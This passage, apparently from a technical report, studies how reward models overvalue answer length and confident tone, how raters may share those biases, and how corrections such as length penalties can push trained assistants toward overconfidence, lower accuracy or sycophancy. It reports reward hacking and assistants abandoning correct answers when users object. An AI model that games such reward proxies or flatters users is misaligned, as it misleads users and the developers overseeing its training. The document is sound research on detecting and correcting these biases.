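| Length | Bharadwaj and colleagues: two versions of each answer | Preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs | Reward models: 60.1% | Opposite average preferences, but no curve |
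| Jargon | Same study | Preferred more jargon in 20.9% | Reward models: 47.5% | A near-even model preference can still be excessive |
| Structure | Same study | Preferred lists about as often as the models | 89.5% | A strong model preference can match people's |
| Sycophancy | Same study | Preferred more agreement in about 50% | Reward models: slightly less often, with 40.6% miscalibration | Averages can match while judgments of individual pairs differ |
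| Vagueness | Same study, with the authors as raters | Disagreed with the reward models on over half of pairs | Reward models: preferred the vague version in about 61% | Clear disagreement, but the raters knew the study's purpose |
| Bold text | Zhang and colleagues: the same response with and without it | None for these pairs | Preferred in 37.5% to 99.25%, depending on the model | Whether the score rises, but not whether it rises too much |
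| Stated confidence score | Leng and colleagues: the same response with a high or low score | None | Preferred high confidence on better and worse responses | Wrong direction when the response is wrong |
| Confident and hedged openings | Zhou and colleagues: opening words without an answer | Relied on plain 86.3%, confident 89.4%, hedged 9.5% | Scores of 4.03, 0.82 and −1.86 | Reliance compared with reward, but not quality |
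| Hedging and truth | Fein and colleagues: correct and incorrect answers, direct or hedged | None; known answers set the expected order | Preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones | Wrong direction for wrong answers, but no human slope |
| Hedging when judging correctness | *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*: answers checked against a reference | Accuracy of 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones | GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of plain correct answers and 73.7% of hedged ones | An error by AI judges about correctness, but no slope for overall quality |

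## When raters share the reward model's bias

The published comparisons treat any difference between models and people as the models' error, which is right only if the people judge the feature correctly. If raters overvalue long answers as much as a reward model does, the two slopes match and the audit does not detect the bias.

### What the excess slope measures

Suppose that quality really rises with length at a rate q, which is the rate people would settle on after checking the answers and thinking them over. The reward model adds an error of b to this rate, and the raters add an error of d. On a common scale,

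reward slope = q + b,

measured quality slope = q + d,

excess slope = (q + b) − (q + d) = b − d.

The designer never needs to know q, because it cancels out. But d does not, and it can change the conclusion (figures are per 100 words):

| Reward model's error (b) | Raters' error (d) | Excess slope (b − d) | What the designer would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | The model overvalues length by 0.20, which is correct |
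| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | The model overvalues length by half the real amount |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | The model treats length properly |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 | The model undervalues length |
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 | The model overvalues length, although it treats length properly |

If d is positive, a positive excess reveals a real fault but understates its size, and a model with an excess of zero may still have the fault. If d is negative, the audit can report a fault that doesn't exist. Hurried raters might have a negative d because long answers take them longer to read. If some of the paid online raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues were rushing, their error accounts for part of the gap between their preference for longer answers and the reward models'. Rushing is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because careful readers would then have to prefer the longer version about 60% of the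 time, almost twice as often as these raters did.

A reward model's error often comes from its raters, since training makes its scores match their choices. If those raters overvalued length by 0.20 and the model learned their preferences accurately, b is also 0.20. An audit with raters from the same pool will measure an excess of 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, and one with judges who are half as biased will measure 0.10. For a model that has learned its training data well, the excess slope measures how much the audit's raters differ from the training raters. This is the main reason to use careful judges, but they help only to the extent that their care reduces the bias.

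### Imperfect standards in medicine

Epidemiologists have studied the same problem in research on diet. Large studies usually ask people how often they eat each food, because questionnaires are cheap. To find out how accurate the answers are, researchers also measure a smaller group's diet with a better method, such as a food diary or repeated interviews about the previous 24 hours. The better method also has errors, so epidemiologists call it an "alloyed gold standard".

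Spiegelman, Schneeweiss and McDermott (1997) proved in *Measurement Error Correction for Logistic Regression Models with an "Alloyed Gold Standard"* that a common correction for questionnaire errors remains unbiased even with an imperfect standard, if the standard's errors are uncorrelated with the questionnaire's. Likewise, raters' random mistakes in an audit don't shift the quality slope on average.

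Rosner, Michels and colleagues (2008) show in *Measurement error correction for nutritional exposures with correlated measurement error* that if people's systematic errors in the questionnaire and the diary are positively correlated, the questionnaire appears to track their diet more closely than it does. For example, someone who leaves biscuits out of both will look like an accurate reporter.

A hypothetical example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows how large the effect can be. Researchers check a new test that detects 80% of typhoid cases against an older test that detects 50% and never gives a false positive. Of 100 patients with typhoid, the older test finds 50. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test detects 40 of those 50, and its estimated detection rate is correct, at 80%. If they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation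 of 0.4, the new test detects 48 of the 50 and appears to detect 96% of cases.

Statistical methods that correct for a flawed reference standard often assume that its errors are independent of the test's errors. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated several methods that make this assumption, and all of them performed poorly when the errors were related. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, found that even a classifier no better than chance could get a fairly high score on a popular accuracy measure when the reference labels contained errors.

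*Using surrogate biomarkers to improve measurement error models in nutritional epidemiology* reports that studies with biomarkers provided evidence that questionnaires and food records have correlated errors. These biomarkers don't depend on what people report. For example, the body excretes nitrogen in proportion to the protein it takes in, so researchers can use a urine sample to estimate how much protein someone ate. But biomarkers of this kind exist only for energy, protein, potassium and sodium.

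Shared errors can be small. Spiegelman and colleagues applied their method to physical activity, vitamins and fats, and found that the correlations between errors tended to be small and that even moderate correlations made little difference to their estimates of disease risk. The effect of shared bias on an audit therefore depends on how biased careful raters are.

### Lawyers and longer documents

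The best evidence on length comes from the follow-up experiment in *JudgmentBench*. Lawyers had originally compared pairs of AI-written legal documents in which the better one was nearly always longer. For the follow-up, the researchers kept the better document and generated a new version of the weaker one that reversed the difference in length. If the better document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs.

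The lawyers preferred the better document in 70.3% of these pairs before the change and in 43.7% after it. The drop was larger when the weaker document was of intermediate quality (74.4% to 42.8%) than when it was good (64.2% to 45.0%).

The researchers divide the original preference into a part linked to length, L, and a remaining part, Q, both in percentage points:

50 + Q + L = 70.3,

50 + Q − L = 43.7.

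Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2L = 26.6, so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the 20.3 points by which the better document's original win rate exceeded 50%. With no difference in length, it would have won 57.0% of the time.

The 95% intervals are wide, at 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 for Q, so length could account for less than half of the preference or nearly all of it. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation allows for differences between the 12 lawyers but not for the fact that several judgments concern the same legal task.

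The equations also assume that the new version differs from the old one only in length. That is doubtful, because a language model that has to write twice as much may add useful analysis. Suppose the additions merit 10 more points for the weaker document. The second equation becomes 50 + Q − 10 − L = 43.7, which makes L 8.3 and Q 12.0. If the model instead padded the document with repetition that merited a loss of 10 points, L would be 18.3 and Q only 2.0.

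Even a correct estimate of L would not be an estimate of d, because part of L may be deserved credit for substance. Lawyers value attention to unusual cases and competing interpretations, and discussing these takes space.

Still, L gives a rough idea of how large d could be. Between two documents that are otherwise equally good, the longer would win 63.3% of the time, which is 0.55 in log-odds. The median length gap in the original study was 595 words. If the gaps in the follow-up were similar and all of L were error, d would be about 0.09 per 100 words. The estimate is rough because the original study found no clear tendency for larger gaps to produce stronger preferences, and people may judge chat answers differently from legal documents.

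These lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience, but they typically spent less than two minutes on each comparison. The result shows that experts can still respond strongly to length, though they might respond less if they took more time.

### What clinicians reward

*Preferred, Not Safer* compares what clinicians prefer with how they rate the same answers on specific criteria. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 choices between AI answers to medical questions. For 5,168 of these choices, the researchers also had the clinician's scores for both answers and the other measurements they needed.

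The preferred answer scored no higher than the other answer for harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons, and no higher for accuracy in 39.0%. Most of those pairs were ties, and the preferred answer scored lower for harmlessness in only 4.0% of comparisons and for accuracy in 2.1%. When two answers are equally safe, choosing the clearer one is reasonable.

The researchers also found that length, clarity and completeness, which they call "surface" features, together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness together (0.588 against 0.551 on a measure of fit called pseudo-R²). But completeness usually makes an answer more useful, so this result doesn't show that clinicians overvalue length. All the features together reached only 0.731, so the two groups largely overlap in what they predict.

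Preferred answers tended to be longer, yet clinicians failed 49.6% of long answers on accuracy, compared with 24.1% of short ones. If length had no other connection with quality, this would suggest that d is positive. But answers to longer case descriptions also failed more often, so the assistants may have written more because the cases were harder.

Collecting more votes would give a more precise estimate of the clinicians' preferences, but it would not make those preferences a better measure of safety. The accuracy and harmlessness scores may not be fully independent of the preferences, since the same clinician gave the scores and made the choice, and an impressive answer could have led to both higher scores and a vote in its favor.

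### Confidence hides errors

Raters can share a reward model's bias towards confidence if a firm tone makes them less likely to notice mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this by instructing language models to respond either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers, who weren't shown the instruction, marked whether each response contained various kinds of error. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

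The crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and missed more when the response was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. A designer who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that caution made responses less accurate.

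The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own judgments were not fully independent. But inattention doesn't explain the crowdworkers' errors well. In a similar experiment, the researchers included some responses to the wrong question as an attention check, and crowdworkers rated these lower over 97% of the time. They also marked these responses as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form an overall impression, which then influences how they judge specific errors.

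In a confidence audit, raters who don't notice that a claim is false may give it credit for firmness, which makes d positive for false claims. Raters may also undervalue the reference improvement. When Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality scores with specific errors, factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals did.

In the earlier example, raters gave 0.15 for 100 extra words and 0.6 for a correction, a ratio of one quarter, while the reward model's score rose half as much for the words as for a correction. If the raters had noticed only half of the errors and given corrections an average of 0.3, their ratio would also have been one half (0.15/0.3). The reward model would then no longer appear to overvalue length, even though the raters' view of length had not changed. Telling raters what the error is before they judge the correction avoids this.

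Assertive responses also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Better responses may sound more assertive, so this correlation alone doesn't show bias. However, Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. The models differed in other ways, so this is only preliminary evidence that training on human preferences increases assertiveness more than quality.

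### Conditions that shift many raters at once

The work of rating may itself cause some biases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material could lead raters to prefer emotionally validating responses. They collected no data from raters, so this remains a hypothesis, but their algebra applies to any shift that raters share, including impatience with long answers.

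Suppose a fraction f of judgments come from raters in an altered state, which changes their probability of choosing one kind of response by δ. The overall probability changes by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53%, and a reward model that fits the choices will score that kind of response 0.12 higher.

Training can enlarge this small error. Developers usually penalise an assistant for departing too far from its original behaviour. Under ideal optimisation, a reward error of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the penalty's strength. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3.

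Adding more raters won't remove the shift. If the unaltered preference is 50%, the estimate will still converge to 53% with enough independent judgments. Correlated judgments from raters who share an office or a schedule are a separate problem, because they make the estimate noisier without changing the average shift.

An audit is most vulnerable to shared bias if its raters work under the same conditions as the training raters, such as for the same contractor with the same hourly targets. A designer can look for effects of these conditions by randomising the order of the questions and comparing quality slopes from the start and end of each working session. If the slope for length falls from 0.20 to 0.05 after three hours, fatigue or impatience is probably affecting the ratings. A stable slope is less informative, because raters may have been biased from the start.

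### Estimating the raters' error

A padding series gives the most direct estimate of d. The added words contain no information, so q should be zero or slightly negative, and any rise in the ratings is error. If ratings rise by 0.06 per 100 words of padding, d is at least 0.06, unless the repetition helps the reader. The same reasoning applies to the reward model and requires no raters. If its score rises by 0.15 per 100 words, b is at least 0.15, but an audit that relied on the ratings would report an excess of only 0.09.

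A designer can also make the less informative answer the longer one, without the uncertainty in *JudgmentBench*. In the bread example, the 200-word content version explains why to avoid the fridge, while the 400-word padding version only repeats the original advice. Both contain everything in the 100-word answer, so the designer knows that the padded version has less information. If many raters still choose it, its length has probably swayed them.

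Neither test shows whether raters overvalue true but unnecessary detail. Raters may recognize that repetition adds nothing and still admire an account of the additives in factory bread. An estimate of d based on padding may therefore be too low for a content series.

**Expert fact-checking.** Hosking and colleagues suggest training and paying a selected pool of raters. When the feature is confidence, it may be better to separate checking from rating. Someone lists the answer's claims in neutral wording, and experts check them without seeing the answer, so its tone can't influence them. The raters then learn which claims are false before they judge the answer. The experts' verdicts carry less risk than an AI fact-checker's would.

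Checking facts corrects raters' beliefs about the claims, but it doesn't stop a long answer from seeming thorough. Fact-checking should therefore reduce d more for confidence than for length.

**Different groups of raters.** Raters with different reading habits may have different biases. Suppose the reward slope is 0.30, and one group's ratings give a quality slope of 0.20 while another's give 0.08. The excess is 0.10 with the first group and 0.22 with the second. Since q is the same for both groups, their values of d must differ by 0.12, but we can't tell from this which group is closer to the truth.

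If the designer has good reason to think that the first group overvalues length and the second undervalues it, the designer can infer that b lies between 0.10 and 0.22. The first group might be specialists who enjoy detail, and the second might be people who read on their phones between other tasks. But if both groups overvalue length, b is below 0.10, and if both undervalue it, b is above 0.22.

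Agreement between groups is also weak evidence that neither has a bias. Food questionnaires and interviews about the past day's meals can agree even when both are wrong, because both depend on memory. Spiegelman and colleagues show how to use a third method to estimate the correlation between two methods' errors, but the third method's errors must be unrelated to those of the other two. An AI judge used as the third method would probably fail that condition, because developers train language models on human preferences too.

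Comprehension tests could play the role that biomarkers play in nutrition. The designer asks readers to use an answer and measures whether they understand the subject or make the right decision, rather than asking them whether the answer is good.

Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, did something similar with records from a university course on AI. They found 1,718 cases in which a student was still confused after an AI tutor's explanation, and examined how the student reacted to the tutor's next response. They estimated the effects of length and concrete elaboration (an analogy, a comparison or an example) together.

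| Feature of the response | Odds ratio for apparent understanding | Odds ratio for further confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more words | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.89) | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.19) |
| Concrete elaboration | 2.08 (1.23 to 3.51) | 0.52 (0.27 to 1.00) |

Among responses that were alike in elaboration and encouraging language, each additional 100 words was associated with 20% lower odds that the student would show understanding. An elaboration was associated with roughly double the odds. In log-odds, one elaboration offset about 330 additional words (0.73/0.22 × 100). A rater who noticed only that a response was long could not tell these effects apart.

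The study doesn't show that shortening a response would help. Students with harder problems may have received longer responses and remained confused because the problems were hard. Only 90 responses contained an elaboration, so the effect of elaboration is uncertain. A language model labelled the students' reactions, and it counted students as understanding if they moved on to a new topic without further confusion, although some of them may have given up. Sharmin and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies length and elaboration separately, which a padding series and a content series would do.

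We can use a reference improvement to put an outcome on the common scale. Suppose that correcting an error raises the share of readers who store bread properly by 12 percentage points, and adding 100 words raises it by 1.5, so the words are worth 1/8 of a correction. If raters' scores put the words at 1/4 of a correction and the reward model's scores put them at 1/2, then d is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8 and b is 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. The ordinary audit would give an excess of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

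Measuring outcomes also has limits. A comprehension test may not measure the time a long answer takes to read, and many requests, such as one for a poem, have no obvious test. For those requests, the designer has to rely on the other methods.

### When people really do prefer longer answers

One could object that much of d isn't an error. An answer is good if it serves its readers, and some of them may prefer longer answers even after careful thought. A worried patient could find a longer explanation reassuring even if it adds no facts. Chen and colleagues found a link between people's requests for longer answers and their ratings, which suggests that such preferences are partly stable. If designers called every such preference a bias, they would be replacing users' tastes with their own.

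The objection is persuasive when well-informed raters still have the preference. A designer can test this by randomly assigning raters to two groups. One group rates the answers as usual. The other also sees which sentences repeat earlier ones, which claims are false, and which details are irrelevant. If the quality slope is 0.20 in the first group and 0.16 in the second, at least 0.04 of the first group's slope probably came from misunderstanding. The remaining 0.16 may reflect both useful content and a real taste for length, and the designer should count both as quality. With a reward slope of 0.30, the excess over the quality slope rises from 0.10 to 0.14.

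Using separate groups is better than asking the same people to reconsider, because people may defend their first choice. The notes must also be neutral, since calling a passage "padding" would tell raters what to think. Even a good test can't show whether raters want what users want. A rater doesn't have to act on the answer, and may admire detail that a user in a hurry would skip.

The objection is much weaker for confidence. Hardly anyone who learns that a claim is false would still want an assistant to state it firmly. If raters lower their scores for confident false claims once they know the truth, their original scores were mistaken, whether or not people generally like a confident tone.

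### Reporting a range

Since the excess slope equals b − d, the designer can estimate b by adding a plausible d to the excess. Nutrition researchers sometimes handle shared errors similarly. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* (Bennett, Landry and colleagues, 2017) reports that some researchers give an upper and a lower limit for a questionnaire's accuracy. The upper limit comes from a method whose estimate may be inflated by the shared errors, and the lower limit from a direct comparison with a biological marker.

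Suppose an audit finds an excess of 0.10 log-odds per 100 words, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.18. The designer thinks d could be as low as −0.05, if some raters were impatient, or as high as 0.10, which is close to the rough figure from the lawyers.

| Assumed d | Estimate of b | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
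| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.28 |

The estimate of b ranges from 0.05 to 0.20, or from −0.03 to 0.28 after allowing for sampling error. The designer should report this range alongside the excess and give the evidence for each limit on d. If that evidence comes from a padding series in the same audit, the bootstrap should recalculate d each time it resamples the prompts.

It also helps to report how large the raters' error would have to be to overturn the result. Here b would be zero only if the raters undervalued length by 0.10 per 100 words. If they rated padded answers slightly higher than the originals, they are unlikely to have undervalued length by that much, and the case against the reward model is stronger than the interval for the excess suggests.

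Clearing a reward model is harder. Suppose the designer would accept a b of up to 0.08, and the excess is zero with an interval of −0.03 to 0.03. If d could be 0.10, b could be as high as 0.13, so the model hasn't passed. With the same precision, the designer could rule out a b above 0.08 only if the excess were −0.05 or lower. Hiring more of the same raters could shrink the interval to almost nothing, but the excess would still have to be about −0.02 or lower. With better evidence that d is at most 0.05, the model would pass with the original excess and interval.

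## Deciding whether the sensitivity is unwanted and correcting it

An audit gives the designer an excess slope with an interval, the result of a padding series, and a range for the raters' error. To reach a decision, the designer also needs a tolerance, the largest excess slope they are willing to leave uncorrected. They should set it before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose one that lets the reward model pass.

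### Setting the tolerance

A small excess slope matters more if training can change the feature a lot. Suppose the lengths of an assistant's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and training penalises departures from the assistant's original behaviour with strength λ. A formula that Lamparth and colleagues derive for linear rewards implies that, under ideal optimisation, an excess slope of e lengthens the average answer by e × σ²/λ. If e is 0.10 per 100 words and λ is 0.1, the excess adds 100 words when σ is 100 words and 400 words when σ is 200.

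Choosing the best of a few drafts usually changes length much less. The longest of four drafts is about one standard deviation longer than average, so if the standard deviation is 100 words, even a reward model that scored length alone would add only about 100 words.

The designer can therefore calculate the tolerance as

tolerance = largest acceptable unearned reward / largest likely change in the feature,

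where unearned reward is any gain in reward beyond the gain in quality. If 0.2 points is the most the designer will accept, the tolerance is 0.20 per 100 words when selection can add 100 words, and 0.05 when training can add 400.

Lamparth and colleagues set their tolerances differently, by default treating a change as zero unless it exceeds its sampling error. That is reasonable for sorting published results, but almost any reward model would pass an audit based on a small study.

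### What each result means

An excess slope counts as positive if its whole 95% interval lies above the tolerance, negative if the whole interval lies below minus the tolerance, and near zero if the whole interval lies between the two. Otherwise it counts as uncertain. For example, an excess of 0.10 with an interval of 0.02 to 0.18 is uncertain if the tolerance is 0.05, even though it differs significantly from zero.

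In the table, the excess slope comes from the assistant's ordinary answers.

| Excess slope | Does padding raise the score? | Conclusion if raters judge length correctly | Conclusion if raters probably overvalue length | What to measure next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Yes | The model rewards extra words | The fault is larger than the excess | How far training lengthens answers |
| Positive | No | The model overvalues added detail | The fault is larger than the excess | Where the plateau starts, and how the model scores reference improvements |
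| Near zero | Yes | Credit for padding offsets too little credit for information | The model also overvalues length on average | A content series |
| Near zero | No | The average shows no fault | The model may share the raters' bias | How raters score padding, and whether the excess varies between prompts |
| Negative | Yes | The model rewards padding but undervalues information | The model may value information correctly | A content series, with raters who know which details are irrelevant |
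| Negative | No | The model gives long answers too little credit | The model may be right and the raters wrong | Ratings from people who know which details are irrelevant |
| Uncertain | Yes | The model rewards padding, but its effect on ordinary answers is unclear | The same | Ratings on new questions |
| Uncertain | No | None yet | None yet | Ratings on new questions, and the raters' response to padding |

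If the raters undervalue length, a positive excess may not be a fault. The padding result depends much less on the raters, so if the score clearly rises with padding, that can justify a correction even when the excess slope is uncertain. If the excess is positive but the score doesn't rise with padding, the model needs a different correction, because a penalty on every word would also lower the scores of padded answers that the model already scores properly.

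### RewardExplainer's rule

He and colleagues use a different rule to decide which suspected biases to act on. When RewardExplainer proposes a reason for a reward model's preference, they keep it as a potential bias only if it meets two conditions:

- The reward model preferred the response that people rejected.
- Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response raises its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers that one's score.

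Many plausible reasons fail the editing test. For the reward model FsfairX, only 48% of the reasons from the best version of the explainer passed in both directions. The researchers used 50 pairs scored by another model, RM-Mistral-7B, to identify six potential biases, including padding, polished wording and adding uses that nobody had asked about.

The rule can find features that a designer would not have thought to test, but it doesn't measure an excess. Suppose a reward model misses a factual error and prefers a long, wrong answer to a short, right one. Adding detail raises the score and removing it lowers the score, so detail counts as a potential bias even if it raises the score exactly as much as it raises human-judged quality. The rule also misses biases that the raters share, and cases where the model prefers the same answer as people but with too large a gap in scores. A designer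 could use RewardExplainer to list candidate features and then measure the excess slope for each.

He et al. also used their list of biases to retrain reward models. They added each bias to responses that people had rejected, then trained the models to keep preferring the other response. On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such biases, RM-Mistral-7B rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the gain may have come from additional training rather than from targeting the biases. For the other two models, the share was about 60%. The method also adds biases only to rejected responses, as Bharadwaj et al. did in the retraining that seems to have overcorrected for lists.

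### Correcting towards the quality slope

The correction should remove the excess and leave the credit that length deserves:

corrected reward = reward − excess slope × (length − reference length).

The reference length can be any fixed number, because changing it shifts every score by the same amount. The excess slope must be in the reward model's own units, so a designer who measured it in log-odds first divides it by k. If there is good evidence that raters overvalue length by d, the designer adds d to the excess before subtracting.

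In the first example, the reward model gave the 100-word answer 1.0 and the 200-word answer 1.8, but the judges rated them only 0.5 apart. Subtracting the excess of 0.3 lowers the longer answer's score to 1.5, which matches the judges' gap. Subtracting the whole reward slope would lower it to 1.0, so the longer answer would get no credit for its extra explanation.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a correction that aims to remove a reward model's sensitivity to length entirely, in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They applied the calibration method of Huang and colleagues, which subtracts the average effect of length, to two reward models and evaluated them on RM-Bench, where the better response is sometimes more elaborately styled and sometimes plainer.

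| Reward model | Accuracy when the better response is more elaborate, before and after | Accuracy when the better response is plainer, before and after | Overall accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4% and 59.6% | 49.8% and 80.1% | 71.3% and 71.3% |
| GRM | 86.7% and 69.5% | 45.7% and 67.0% | 68.0% and 68.9% |

Before the correction, FsfairX was much better at recognising good answers when they were elaborate than when they were plain. The correction made it much better at recognising plain good answers and left its overall accuracy unchanged.

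Shinoda and colleagues also trained two assistants on preferences from reward models corrected with either this calibration or a simple length penalty. In seven of the eight combinations, the assistant's win rate on AlpacaEval was lower than with the uncorrected reward model. The researchers suggest that the corrections penalised long answers more than necessary. However, the length-adjusted win rate rose in all eight. These results don't show whether the assistants improved, because the ordinary win rate includes any bias the AI judge has towards length, and the adjusted one may remove credit that longer answers deserve.

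Trying to remove a reward model's sensitivity to a feature during data collection can also overshoot, so that the model penalizes the feature. Fein and colleagues attribute the newer reward models' penalty on verbose correct solutions to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for length.

### Correcting beyond a plateau

Once quality levels off, nearly all of the reward slope is excess. Suppose the reward slope is 0.30 per 100 words at every length, while the quality slope is 0.20 per 100 words up to 400 words and zero after that. The designer should subtract 0.10 from the reward for each 100 words up to 400, and 0.30 for each 100 words beyond that.

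Compared with a 100-word answer, an 800-word answer then loses 0.30 for the first 300 extra words and 1.20 for the next 400. Its lead falls from 2.10 to 0.60, which equals the gain in quality. Subtracting the average excess of 0.21 per 100 words would give the same total but distribute it wrongly. The first 300 extra words would add only about 0.26 to the score instead of 0.60, and the 400 words past the plateau would still add 0.34.

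For curves that bend gradually, the general formula is

corrected reward = reward − (reward curve at this length − quality curve at this length),

with both curves set to zero at the shortest version and fitted separately for each type of question.

A correction based on word count treats padding and information alike. It is right on average for the mix of the two in the audit set, but becomes wrong if training changes that mix. When the padding and content series have very different excess slopes, it is probably better to retrain the reward model on padding pairs and content pairs. The original should score at least as high as its padded version, and the score gap in a content pair should match the gap in quality.

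### What a length penalty did in training

A correction can also change features it doesn't target. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small assistant, with a reward model from the Skywork family. They used GRPO, a training method that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and trained four assistants at each setting. The table gives averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for some of them.

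| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 (194 to 212) | 188 | 170 (161 to 179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 (0.78 to 0.82) | 0.82 | 0.84 (0.82 to 0.85) |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions | 0.56 (0.53 to 0.58) | 0.52 | 0.41 (0.29 to 0.52) |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objected | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

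The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the assistants also became more confident and less accurate on open questions. Without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed close to their levels before training, so the penalty caused the change. Sycophancy, measured by how often the assistants abandoned correct answers, did not change significantly. A designer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success.

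Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. They attribute it to the penalty discouraging hedges, but did not test this directly. Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell. Rising confidence accounts for only 0.04 of the increase. They also did not check whether the penalised assistants declined to answer more often.

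The experiment used one assistant, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the interval for accuracy under the largest penalty is wide. The penalties were fixed amounts, chosen without measuring the quality slope. The results show that a length penalty can do serious damage elsewhere, but a correction that removed only the reward slope's excess over the quality slope might do less.

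### A calibration that passed its own check

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested Huang and colleagues' calibration on five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, with all responses pooled, the calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a pooled correlation mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt, and only differences of the second kind affect which answer a reward model selects.

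Within prompts, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three models that had scored longer answers higher now scored shorter ones higher, and one that had already scored shorter answers higher did so more strongly. The correlation weakened for only two models, the oldest and one of the three that changed direction.

The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of several answers. Calibration significantly lowered the length-adjusted win rate of the picks for two models and raised it for two others. On school mathematics problems, one model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The researchers used the calibration's default strength, and tuning it for each model might have helped. A correlation between score and length within prompts isn't itself a fault if quality also varies with length. But a pooled correlation near zero doesn't show that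 a correction has worked.

### Why the audit set can't certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score calculated from the audit set alone can certify that a correction will improve an assistant, even if the score uses the true quality of every response in the set.

Their proof uses one reward model, one correction and one audit set, but four different starting assistants. The reward is the sum of length, confidence and substance, and only substance is real quality. The correction removes length from the sum. Every audit score is the same in all four cases because only the starting assistant differs, and it isn't part of the audit.

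When training stops rewarding length, an assistant also writes less of whatever tended to accompany length in its own answers. In the proof, the average of each other feature changes by minus its covariance with length, divided by λ. The results therefore depend on the starting assistant:

| The starting assistant's longer answers are | Change in quality | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less substantial | Rises | None |
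| Less substantial and more confident | Rises | Falls |
| Slightly more substantial and more confident | Falls | Falls |
| More substantial | Falls | None |

If longer answers contain more hedges, removing the credit for length would make the assistant sound more confident, which would match the result of the training experiment.

The proof shows that audit scores can fail, not that they usually do. It relies on the audit responses differing from those the starting assistant writes. If the audit set comes from that assistant and λ is known, a designer can estimate the outcome of training by weighting each audit response in proportion to e^(reward/λ). This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the assistant rarely wrote before. Audit scores also have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a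 rank correlation of 0.75 with results when the models selected responses, and 0.61 when the models were used to train an assistant.

They also prove that a designer can tell the four outcomes apart by comparing an assistant trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The comparison must measure the change in true quality and in every other unwanted feature. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all of this evidence.

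### Repeating the comparison after the correction

A designer can put this into practice as follows:

1. Generate several answers to each new prompt, and select the best with the original reward and again with the corrected reward. If the reward will train an assistant, do a short training run with each.
2. Have careful judges compare the two sets of answers without knowing which reward produced them.
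3. Measure length, confidence and sycophancy in both sets. Confidence needs a comparison with correctness, and sycophancy needs a test such as whether the assistant abandons correct answers when a user objects.
4. Write new padding and content series from the new answers, and estimate the excess slopes again.
5. Repeat the test with at least one other starting assistant from a different family of models.

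Selecting from drafts is an easy first test, but it can't detect behaviour that appears only when training moves the assistant far from its original answers. New series are needed because the corrected reward may have changed what the assistant's extra words contain. If the assistant now pads less, the old excess slope may be too large, in which case the correction will start to penalise useful information.

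The three features need tracking together because they are connected. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it did not clearly do so in their training experiment.

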